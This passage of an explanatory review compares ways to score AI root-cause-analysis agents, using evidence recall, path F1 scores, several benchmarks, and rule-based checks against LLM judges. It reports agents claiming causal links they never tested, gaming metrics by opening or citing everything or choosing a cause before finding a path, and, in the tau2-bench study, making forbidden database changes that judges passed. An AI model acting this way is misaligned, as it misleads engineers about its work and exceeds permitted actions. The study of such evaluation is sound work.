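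After two rounds, Kwok tested the model on about 500 cases it had not trained on. Accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of correct answers that were grounded rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. In 500 cases, that would mean about 184 correct answers instead of 146, and about 10 of those correct answers would be unsupported instead of 24.

The reward included a bonus for evidence recall, so the model may have learned to open items on the path without learning to use them. A control experiment suggests that the bonus wasn't the main reason for the change. On renamed columns, rewarding only correct answers cut the unsupported share from 62% to 29%, and adding the bonus cut it further to 21%. The model apparently became more thorough because thorough attempts succeeded more often.

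When Kwok instead trained the model to copy example investigations that followed the reference path, the unsupported share rose to 52% and accuracy fell to 17.1%.

The gain from rewarding evidence may not carry over to stronger models. Kwok used a related procedure on a 27-billion-parameter model that already found 58.6% of the causes in the main test. Its accuracy rose to 60.6%, while its unsupported share barely changed, from 13.3% to 13.0%.

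### Node F1 and Edge F1

Evidence recall describes the agent's investigation. Lu and colleagues also scored its final account of how the fault spread. They collected 5,000 runs by giving the same 500 incidents to ten combinations of agent design and language model. At the end of each run, the agent had to name the service that caused the failure and list the links along which the fault had travelled. Two measures compare this list with the true path:

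Node F1 = 2 × services in both paths / (services in the agent's path + services in the true path)

Edge F1 = 2 × links in both paths / (links in the agent's path + links in the true path)

A link counts as correct only if it has the right direction. Suppose the true path is A → B → C → D and the agent reports A → C → D. The true path has four services and the agent's has three, all of them correct, so Node F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86. The true path has three links and the agent's has two, but they share only C → D, so Edge F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.40. If the agent had reported the whole path backwards, Node F1 would be 1 and Edge F1 would be 0.

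The table shows five of the ten combinations. ThinkDepth.ai and Claude Code are general-purpose agents, while OpsAgent and mABC are built for root cause analysis.

| Agent and model | Correct cause | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Edge F1 when the cause was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkDepth.ai with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.6% | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
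| ThinkDepth.ai with Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.2% | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| OpsAgent with Qwen3.5-Plus | 45.8% | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| mABC with Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.6% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Even when an agent named the correct cause, its account of the path was usually incomplete or partly wrong. No combination had an average Edge F1 above 0.67 on the incidents it got right. Replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ThinkDepth.ai raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points but increased this average only from 0.66 to 0.67. Scoring only the named cause would show the large gain in accuracy but not that the explanations of correct diagnoses had hardly improved.

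Longer paths made the cause harder to find for most agents. Claude Code found it in 89.5% of incidents where the fault was two links from the alert, but in only 57.1% where it was five links away. ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 88.2% to 85.7%.

Edge F1 was lower than Node F1 for all ten combinations, and Lu and colleagues conclude that links are harder to recover than services. This is plausible, because an unusual metric can reveal an affected service, while recovering a link requires knowing which service affected which. But part of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated. In the example above, leaving out B loses one service, but it loses two links and adds a false one, so this single omission reduces Node F1 to 0.86 and Edge F1 to 0.40.

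The agents also reported links they hadn't tested. Lu and colleagues checked for such omissions in 684 runs on another set of incidents, with six agent designs and two models. In 57.3% of the runs, the agent claimed that a fault had passed between two services without examining the requests between them. Edge F1 gives full credit for such a link if it is correct, so an agent that has found the cause may score well by guessing the likely route.

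Lu and colleagues then added instructions and tools that helped agents survey the available data and check their conclusions against it. The share of runs with an untested link fell to 44.7%. On these incidents, accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of agent and model, and Edge F1 rose in 11.

### Correct services with a verified path

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question in *OpenRCA 2.0*, using 500 incidents from several systems. They also traced the known fault's effects forward to the symptom, which is more certain than working backwards because many faults can produce the same symptom. They tested 11 language models.

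On average, the 11 models identified at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0% of cases, and in 61.5% they also connected that service to the symptom by a verified path. Lu and colleagues later quoted the first figure as 76.0% of agents, but it is a share of cases.

If both percentages refer to all cases, as the wording suggests, the models identified the right service without a verified path in 14.5% of cases. That is about 19% of the cases in which they identified the right service, close to the 18% in DataTrace. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two benchmarks define a supported answer differently.

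Requiring at least one correct service is also a generous standard, because an agent can meet it while naming several wrong services or missing a second cause. The models named exactly the right set of causes in only 20.7% of cases.

### Complete evidence in Cloud-OpsBench

Cloud-OpsBench sets a stricter standard for evidence. It contains 754 incidents from two demonstration systems, an online shop and a train-booking service. For each incident, Wang and colleagues recorded the responses to hundreds or thousands of possible tool calls. An agent chooses which calls to make and receives the recorded responses, so every agent investigates the same evidence. In a live system, the same planted fault could vary in severity between runs.

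The researchers list the facts that an agent must establish in each case and combine them into a logical rule. One form of the rule is

M1 and (M2 or (M3 and M4))

where each M is a fact that certain tool results can establish. Suppose a service sends requests to any program with a particular label, and someone misspells the label. M1 could be that the service can't find a program to receive its requests. M2 could be a tool result that shows the mismatch directly. Alternatively, the agent could look up the label that the service expects (M3) and the label on the programs (M4). If it establishes only M1 and M3, it may guess the cause correctly, but its evidence is incomplete.

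GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the online-shop cases and 29.4% of the train-booking cases. These are shares of all cases, including those it got wrong, so they aren't directly comparable with DataTrace's 18%. The best of the 11 models tested diagnosed 78% and 68% of cases correctly, and GPT-5 can't have done better, so at least 42% of its correct diagnoses on each system had incomplete evidence.

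The three benchmarks can then be put on roughly the same scale:

| Benchmark | Share of correct answers without enough support | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|
| DataTrace, seven models | 18% | The agent inspected at least half of the reference path |
| *OpenRCA 2.0*, 11 models | About 19% | A verified path connects the named service to the symptom |
| Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 only | At least 42% | Tool results established every fact required by the rule |

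Cloud-OpsBench counts an agent as unsupported even if it established most of the required facts, so the higher figure doesn't show that its agents were more careless. Both DataTrace and Cloud-OpsBench give the agent a list of possible fault types, which makes a correct guess easier than in an open-ended investigation.

### Paths that are only possible

Riddell and colleagues used a weaker test, checking only whether the reported path is possible in the system graph. If the agent reports A → C → D, a program checks that A is connected to C and C to D. The path can pass this test even if the fault went through B or started somewhere else.

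Checking this kind of path validity can catch invented connections, and it doesn't require knowing the true path, so engineers could do it during a live incident if they have an up-to-date map of the system. But a valid path is weak evidence for a diagnosis, because in a densely connected system many wrong causes have a possible route to the same alert. If an agent can look up routes with a tool, as it could in that study, it can pick a cause first and then find a valid path from it to the alert.

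### Items inspected, items cited and links asserted

An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose an agent in the exchange-rate case opens the exchange rates, the payments and the dashboard figure. It correctly blames the exchange rates, but it cites only the dashboard figure as evidence and says the error passed directly from the exchange rates to the revenue table and then to the dashboard.

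| Measure | What it counts | This agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence recall | Items on the reference path that the agent opened | 2 of 3, so the diagnosis is grounded |
| Reference validity | Citations that pass the existence and quotation checks | 1 of 1, if it quotes the figure correctly |
| Citations on the path | Cited items that belong to the reference path | 0 of 1 |
| Node F1 | Components in the reported path | 0.86 |
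| Edge F1 | Links in the reported path | 0.40 |
| Path validity | Whether every reported link is possible | Fails, because the revenue table doesn't read the exchange rates directly |

DataTrace asks agents to submit the evidence for their answers, but its recall formula uses the items they opened. This agent would therefore pass even though it cites nothing that points to the exchange rates. An engineer reading its explanation would see only the faulty revenue figure as evidence, along with an incorrect account of how the error spread.

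Evidence recall is a reasonable measure of how well an agent investigates. To score the explanation itself, an evaluator should compare the cited items and the reported links with the known path. For Wi-Fi failures, Henry and colleagues compared the frames a model cited with a reference set. Edge F1 measures how well the reported links match the known path.

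## What rule-based checks miss and what a judge can add

Fixed rules can pass a bad explanation or mark down a good one, and an agent can learn to satisfy them without finding the fault.

### Real records that prove nothing

A valid reference may be irrelevant to the claim. For example, an agent might blame a memory leak and cite a log line that records the service starting normally.

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measured a cruder form of this mistake, treating evidence as sufficient because it exists. In each of its 64 synthetic cases, a scorer must decide whether the stored records of an agent's decision establish eight facts, including who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. Solozobov removed or altered evidence in known ways, for example by deleting the policy but leaving an otherwise valid log. A rule that only checked for a trace wrongly called the evidence sufficient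 in 75% of cases. A stricter scorer that examined each fact separately never made this error, but its average accuracy on those facts was only 56%. A scorer that called everything insufficient would also avoid false approvals.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested a rule that required every identifier, file path and number in an answer to appear in something a tool had returned. The test covered 1,917 runs in which three models answered questions about where functions and classes were defined in Python projects. Under the rule, 20.9% of the answers counted as grounded, compared with only 6.4% under a judge that read the whole run.

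Elkoussy and Perez conclude that an answer must pass the rule for the judge to accept it, but that passing is not enough. Their figures contradict the first claim. The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of runs, which is possible only if both accepted about 2.5% and the judge accepted another 4% that the rule rejected. Most of the answers the judge accepted had therefore failed the rule. Kappa was 0.09, so the two agreed little more often than they would by chance, and the comparison can't show which was right more often.

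The rule also passes any answer that contains nothing to check. When instructed to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, Gemma-4-31B raised its share of correct, grounded answers from 0% to 3.4%, but its share of incorrect answers that passed the rule rose from 1.6% to 9.7%. Most of the extra passes were refusals. A vague diagnosis with one safe citation could also get a perfect validity score. Evaluators can prevent this by requiring a reference for each essential part of the diagnosis, such as the faulty component, what changed and how the change caused the symptom.

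### Good investigations that lose marks

DataTrace accepts only one evidence path per task. Kwok found that in 7 of the 64 tasks in the main test, an agent could follow a single shortest route from the symptom to the cause and inspect less than half of the reference path. In some of these tasks, the reference path combines the routes from several symptoms. DataTrace could then count a correct diagnosis as a lucky guess even though the agent had traced the fault properly.

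Evaluators can list several acceptable routes, as Cloud-OpsBench does with its "or" rules. They can also have a person review correct diagnoses that fail the evidence check. Kwok's main test had only 75 such diagnoses.

Precision can penalise good work too. An engineer who opens three healthy tables to rule them out will have lower precision than one who goes straight to a first guess. In one of Kwok's additional tests, on 43 tasks built from real database schemas, GPT-5 found the cause in 43% of runs and GPT-4o mini in 11%. Yet GPT-5's evidence F1 was slightly lower, at 0.52 compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o mini.

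### Agents that open or cite everything

An agent can get full evidence recall by opening every item it can reach. This lowers its precision, but reduces its F1 score less in a small system. If the path has three items, opening all 30 items in a large pipeline gives an F1 of 0.18, while opening all six in a small one gives 0.67.

An agent can also open an item without using it. In another of Kwok's tests, GPT-5 reached 88% of the reference reasoning steps on an online-shop pipeline but justified only 68% of them, according to a judge model.

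Scoring the items an agent cites instead of the ones it opens helps, especially with a limit of two or three references per claim. The agent can list the alternatives it ruled out in a separate field, so that checking them doesn't count against it. But an agent with a map of the system could still guess a cause and cite one abnormal metric from every component between that cause and the alert. These references might all be valid and on the path, so someone still has to decide whether they support the agent's account.

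### Unknown causes and extra work

In a live incident, engineers may never establish the true cause, so the evaluator has no path to compare with the agent's. Reference checks still work, but they can't show whether the diagnosis is right.

People also have to write the rules. Elkoussy and Perez could generate theirs from known solutions, but they note that experts would have to write them for real deployments. They also note that they did not study how mistakes in the rules would affect the scores.

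Requiring exact references also makes the agent keep track of identifiers and copy text precisely, which could lower its accuracy, particularly if the model is small. An evaluator can measure this effect by running the agent on the same incidents with and without the requirement.

Compliance may also depend on what happens after an agent breaks a rule. Elkoussy and Perez enforced rules about the order and content of seven models' tool calls. Blocking a bad call with a warning, but letting the agent insist, improved compliance for five models. Three models complied least under a harsher version that ended the run after repeated violations. This suggests letting an agent correct a reference that fails a check, while keeping the original submission for scoring.

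### A rule and a judge on the same actions

The November 2026 study *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compared a simple rule with LLM judges on tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers by reading and changing a database. The agents completed 2,160 episodes, each covering one customer's request from start to finish.

The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a correct solution. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, instead read the conversation and the tool calls. The simple rule checked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

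When the judge scored the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed an episode that the benchmark had failed. It passed 929 of the benchmark's 1,007 failed episodes.

Two people also labelled 120 episodes. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel. The rule caught all 11. The judge passed all 11 when it received shortened transcripts, and 10 when it received full ones. The table shows the results with full transcripts, including those for a stronger judge:

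| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy document | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made GPT-5.6 Sol catch every forbidden change, but it also made the model fail most of the correct episodes.

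The rule's perfect result was almost guaranteed, because this group included only episodes in which the change was unexpected, which is what the rule detects. It did much worse on the wider group of 53 episodes in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, missing 29. In 25 of those 29, a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

Eleven cases is also a small sample. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of them, but its true pass rate could be from about 23% to 83%. The result for GPT-4.1 mini is clearer, because a judge that usually catches such changes would be very unlikely to pass 10 or 11 of the 11.

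The study didn't test the rule and a judge together, but its counts give a rough estimate of how they would have done. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging without the policy document, caught 34 of the 53 wrong decisions, and the rule caught six forbidden changes that Sol missed. If a failing verdict from either were enough to fail an episode, together they would have caught at least 40 of the 53 wrong decisions and failed between 11 and 13 of the 55 fully correct episodes. The benchmark's own scoring, which needs a complete solution for every task, caught 40 wrong decisions and failed nine fully correct episodes.

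All of this concerns agents' actions rather than their explanations. Whether an agent changed a database is a recorded fact, but deciding whether a log line supports a causal claim usually requires interpreting the line. The study supports using rules for factual questions, but it doesn't show that rules can assess explanations.

### Dividing sixteen kinds of failure

The table divides Riddell and colleagues' sixteen kinds of reasoning failure into those that need a judge and those that don't, by applying their definitions to an agent that submits claims with references. Riddell and colleagues did not make this division themselves, and it is based on analysis rather than an experiment.

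| Failure | Can a rule decide? | What the rule can do, or what needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Yes | Look up the cited record |
| Wrong time order | Yes | Compare the times of the records cited for cause and effect |
| Arithmetic error | Yes | Repeat the calculation with the stored values |
| Treating an imagined tool result as real | Yes | Look for the result in the tool log |
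| Misreading a metric | In part | Check the direction and unit, but not what the value implies |
| Blaming the component that shows the symptom | In part | Compare it with the true cause, if known |
| Unsupported causal link | In part | Reject an impossible link, but not confirm a possible one |
| Blaming one copy of a service without good reason | In part | Check whether the agent inspected the other copies |
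| Keeping a belief despite contrary evidence | In part | Flag a claim that conflicts with a value the agent saw later |
| Repetition without progress | In part | Count identical tool calls, but not reworded reasoning |
| Self-contradiction | In part | Find two different values for the same quantity |
| Insufficient evidence | No | How much evidence the claim needs |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | No | Which records deserved attention |
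| Excessive speculation | No | When speculation stops being useful |
| Anchoring on one hypothesis | No | Whether the agent took alternatives seriously |
| Invalid inference | No | Whether the conclusion follows |

Each "yes" depends on suitable data. To check for an arithmetic error, for example, the program needs a record of the values the agent used and what it did with them. Checking time order also requires care, because a cause may appear in a once-a-minute metric later than its effect appears in a log.

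When researchers plant the fault, they can list in advance the facts that a diagnosis must establish, as Cloud-OpsBench does. They can then use a rule to decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

Riddell and colleagues found that the failures most strongly associated with wrong diagnoses were anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and keeping a belief despite contrary evidence. Rules can't fully detect any of these four. They can detect arithmetic errors, but those were rare. A diagnosis could therefore pass every rule and still have any of these four failures. However, the associations depend on GPT-5's labels and don't show that the failures caused the wrong diagnoses.

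### A checklist written by engineers

A judge has to assess what the rules can't, and it can be given much more specific questions than "How good is this explanation?" *GALA* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checklist called SURE-Score for reports on failures in online services. It covers whether evidence supports the reasoning, whether engineers could carry out the proposed actions, whether the diagnosis is specific, and whether the report leads logically from symptoms to cause.

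Eight engineers with four to ten years of experience and four language models described what they looked for in each area. Another model merged their answers into yes-or-no questions. Two judge models, Qwen3 and Llama-4-Maverick, answered each question separately for every report, with an expert-checked reference report for comparison. A program converted the share of "yes" answers in each area into a score from 1 to 5.

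Three engineers also graded 540 reports without using the judges' scores. The rank correlation between their ratings and the judges' averages was 0.92. This correlation is based on only 20 pairs of average scores, so it shows that the checklist ranks systems much as engineers do, but not that the checklist scores individual reports accurately.

The judges disagreed about evidence even when they answered yes-or-no questions. On one of the two test systems, Qwen3 gave reports from the researchers' own diagnostic agent an average evidence score of 1.8, Llama-4-Maverick gave them 5.0, and the engineers gave them 4.2. Tian and colleagues think Qwen3 gave credit only for exact quotations from logs or metrics, while Llama-4-Maverick also accepted paraphrases. A rule could check whether a quotation is exact, and the judge could then decide whether the quoted record supports the claim.

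### Rules first, then narrow questions

A combined design could work as follows:

1. The agent submits its claims and references, and the validator checks each reference. Other rules check calculations, time order and whether the reported links are possible.
2. A claim that fails a rule stays failed, whatever the judge thinks of it.
3. For each remaining claim, the judge receives the claim and the full cited records, but not the agent's prose. It answers whether the records support the claim, contradict it or are not enough to decide, and quotes the words it relied on.
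4. The judge answers a few yes-or-no questions about the whole diagnosis, written by engineers, such as whether the agent tested another explanation.
5. The evaluator reports the results of the rules and the judge separately.

If the judge could overturn a failed check, a diagnosis that cites an invented log line could pass because its explanation is persuasive. If a rule contains a mistake, such as a wrong time-zone conversion, the evaluator should correct the rule and rerun it on every diagnosis instead of letting the judge make exceptions.

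Withholding the agent's prose from the judge gives the agent less room to persuade it, and asking about one claim at a time suits judges that miss small errors in long texts. But the judge needs the complete records. The tau2-bench study also used GPT-4.1 mini to check planned database changes before the agent made them. In one episode, the model rejected a valid change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the order's status, which appeared at character 950 of a tool result. The model had received only the first 800 characters.

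A program can check the judge's quotations too. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a similar step for some of its scores, in which the researchers accept a score only if the cited tool calls and quotations appear in the trajectory. This removes invented evidence, but judges can still differ in strictness. On one measure, the two judges in that study gave the same runs average scores of 0.427 and 0.597, although they ranked the runs similarly (rank correlation 0.92).

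If a diagnosis passes only when the judge accepts every claim, a fully supported diagnosis is more likely to be rejected the more claims it contains. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of supported claims and its errors are independent. It would accept all the claims in a diagnosis with four supported claims only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, so about a third of such diagnoses would be rejected. The evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting how many claims the judge accepted.

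The judge's results also need an audit record. Solozobov requires anyone who uses an LLM judge with DEMM-Bench to report the model, the prompt version, the variation between repeat runs, and the rates of malformed output, disagreement between judges, and abstention. The abstention rate is useful because "not enough to decide" is a permitted answer, and a judge that returns it for most claims adds little. The evaluator still needs human labels to measure the judge's errors, and an anchor set to detect drift.

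This design would reduce the judge's role, but nobody has shown that it produces better scores for diagnoses. A direct test would compare its scores and an ordinary judge's scores with expert ratings of the same explanations.

### Running the repair

Another way to avoid a judge is to have the agent repair the fault and then test the system. *Executable Ground Truth* (C and Yashwanth) introduces TraceRoot, a benchmark in which the agent reads logs and edits the faulty source file. A program then tries to reproduce the original failure from end to end. Three reasoning models repaired all five incidents, while three other models repaired one each and mostly failed because they never finished. Five incidents are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but an evaluator who read only final reports could miss this kind of failure.

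Before relying on a repair test, an evaluator should confirm that it fails on the broken system. Kwok ran a do-nothing program on 43 cases, and it passed the repair test in 56% of them, the same rate as GPT-5. Many of the pipelines tolerated the planted fault, so their tests passed without a repair.

A successful repair is weak evidence that the agent's explanation is correct, because the agent might reverse every recent change and remove the fault without knowing which change caused it. *MicroRemed* (2025) tests repair separately from diagnosis, by giving the model a report of the injected failure and checking only whether the model's repair instructions restore the service.

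### One diagnosis through the combined design

In Kwok's exchange-rate case, the researchers also planted a misleading issue in the project's tracker that blames the dashboard query. Suppose an agent correctly names the exchange-rate table as the cause and submits five claims:

| Claim | Rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| The dashboard shows $124 million instead of $127 million | Pass | Supported |
| The exchange-rate table supplied the previous day's rates | Pass | Supported |
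| The payments table used those rates to convert payments into dollars | Pass | Supported |
| The dashboard query is not at fault | Pass | Contradicted |
| The old rates reduced revenue by 3% | Fail | Not asked |

For the fourth claim, the agent cites the tracker issue. The reference passes because the issue exists and the agent quotes it correctly. The claim is true, but the issue attributes the problem to the query, which is evidence against the claim. The agent should have cited the query itself.

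The fifth claim fails because the agent confused $3 million with 3%. The program divides 3 by 127 and gets 2.4%, which doesn't round to 3%. This claim isn't sent to the judge, so the judge can't dismiss the error as minor.

The judge also answers "no" when asked whether the agent tested another explanation, because the agent dismissed the dashboard query without examining it. The evaluator reports that the cause is correct, that four of the five claims passed the rules, and that the judge found support for three of those four.

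If the agent then corrects the date filter and reruns the pipeline, the dashboard will show $127 million and the agent will pass the repair test. That test alone would not reveal that the agent had overstated the loss or cited evidence against its own claim.
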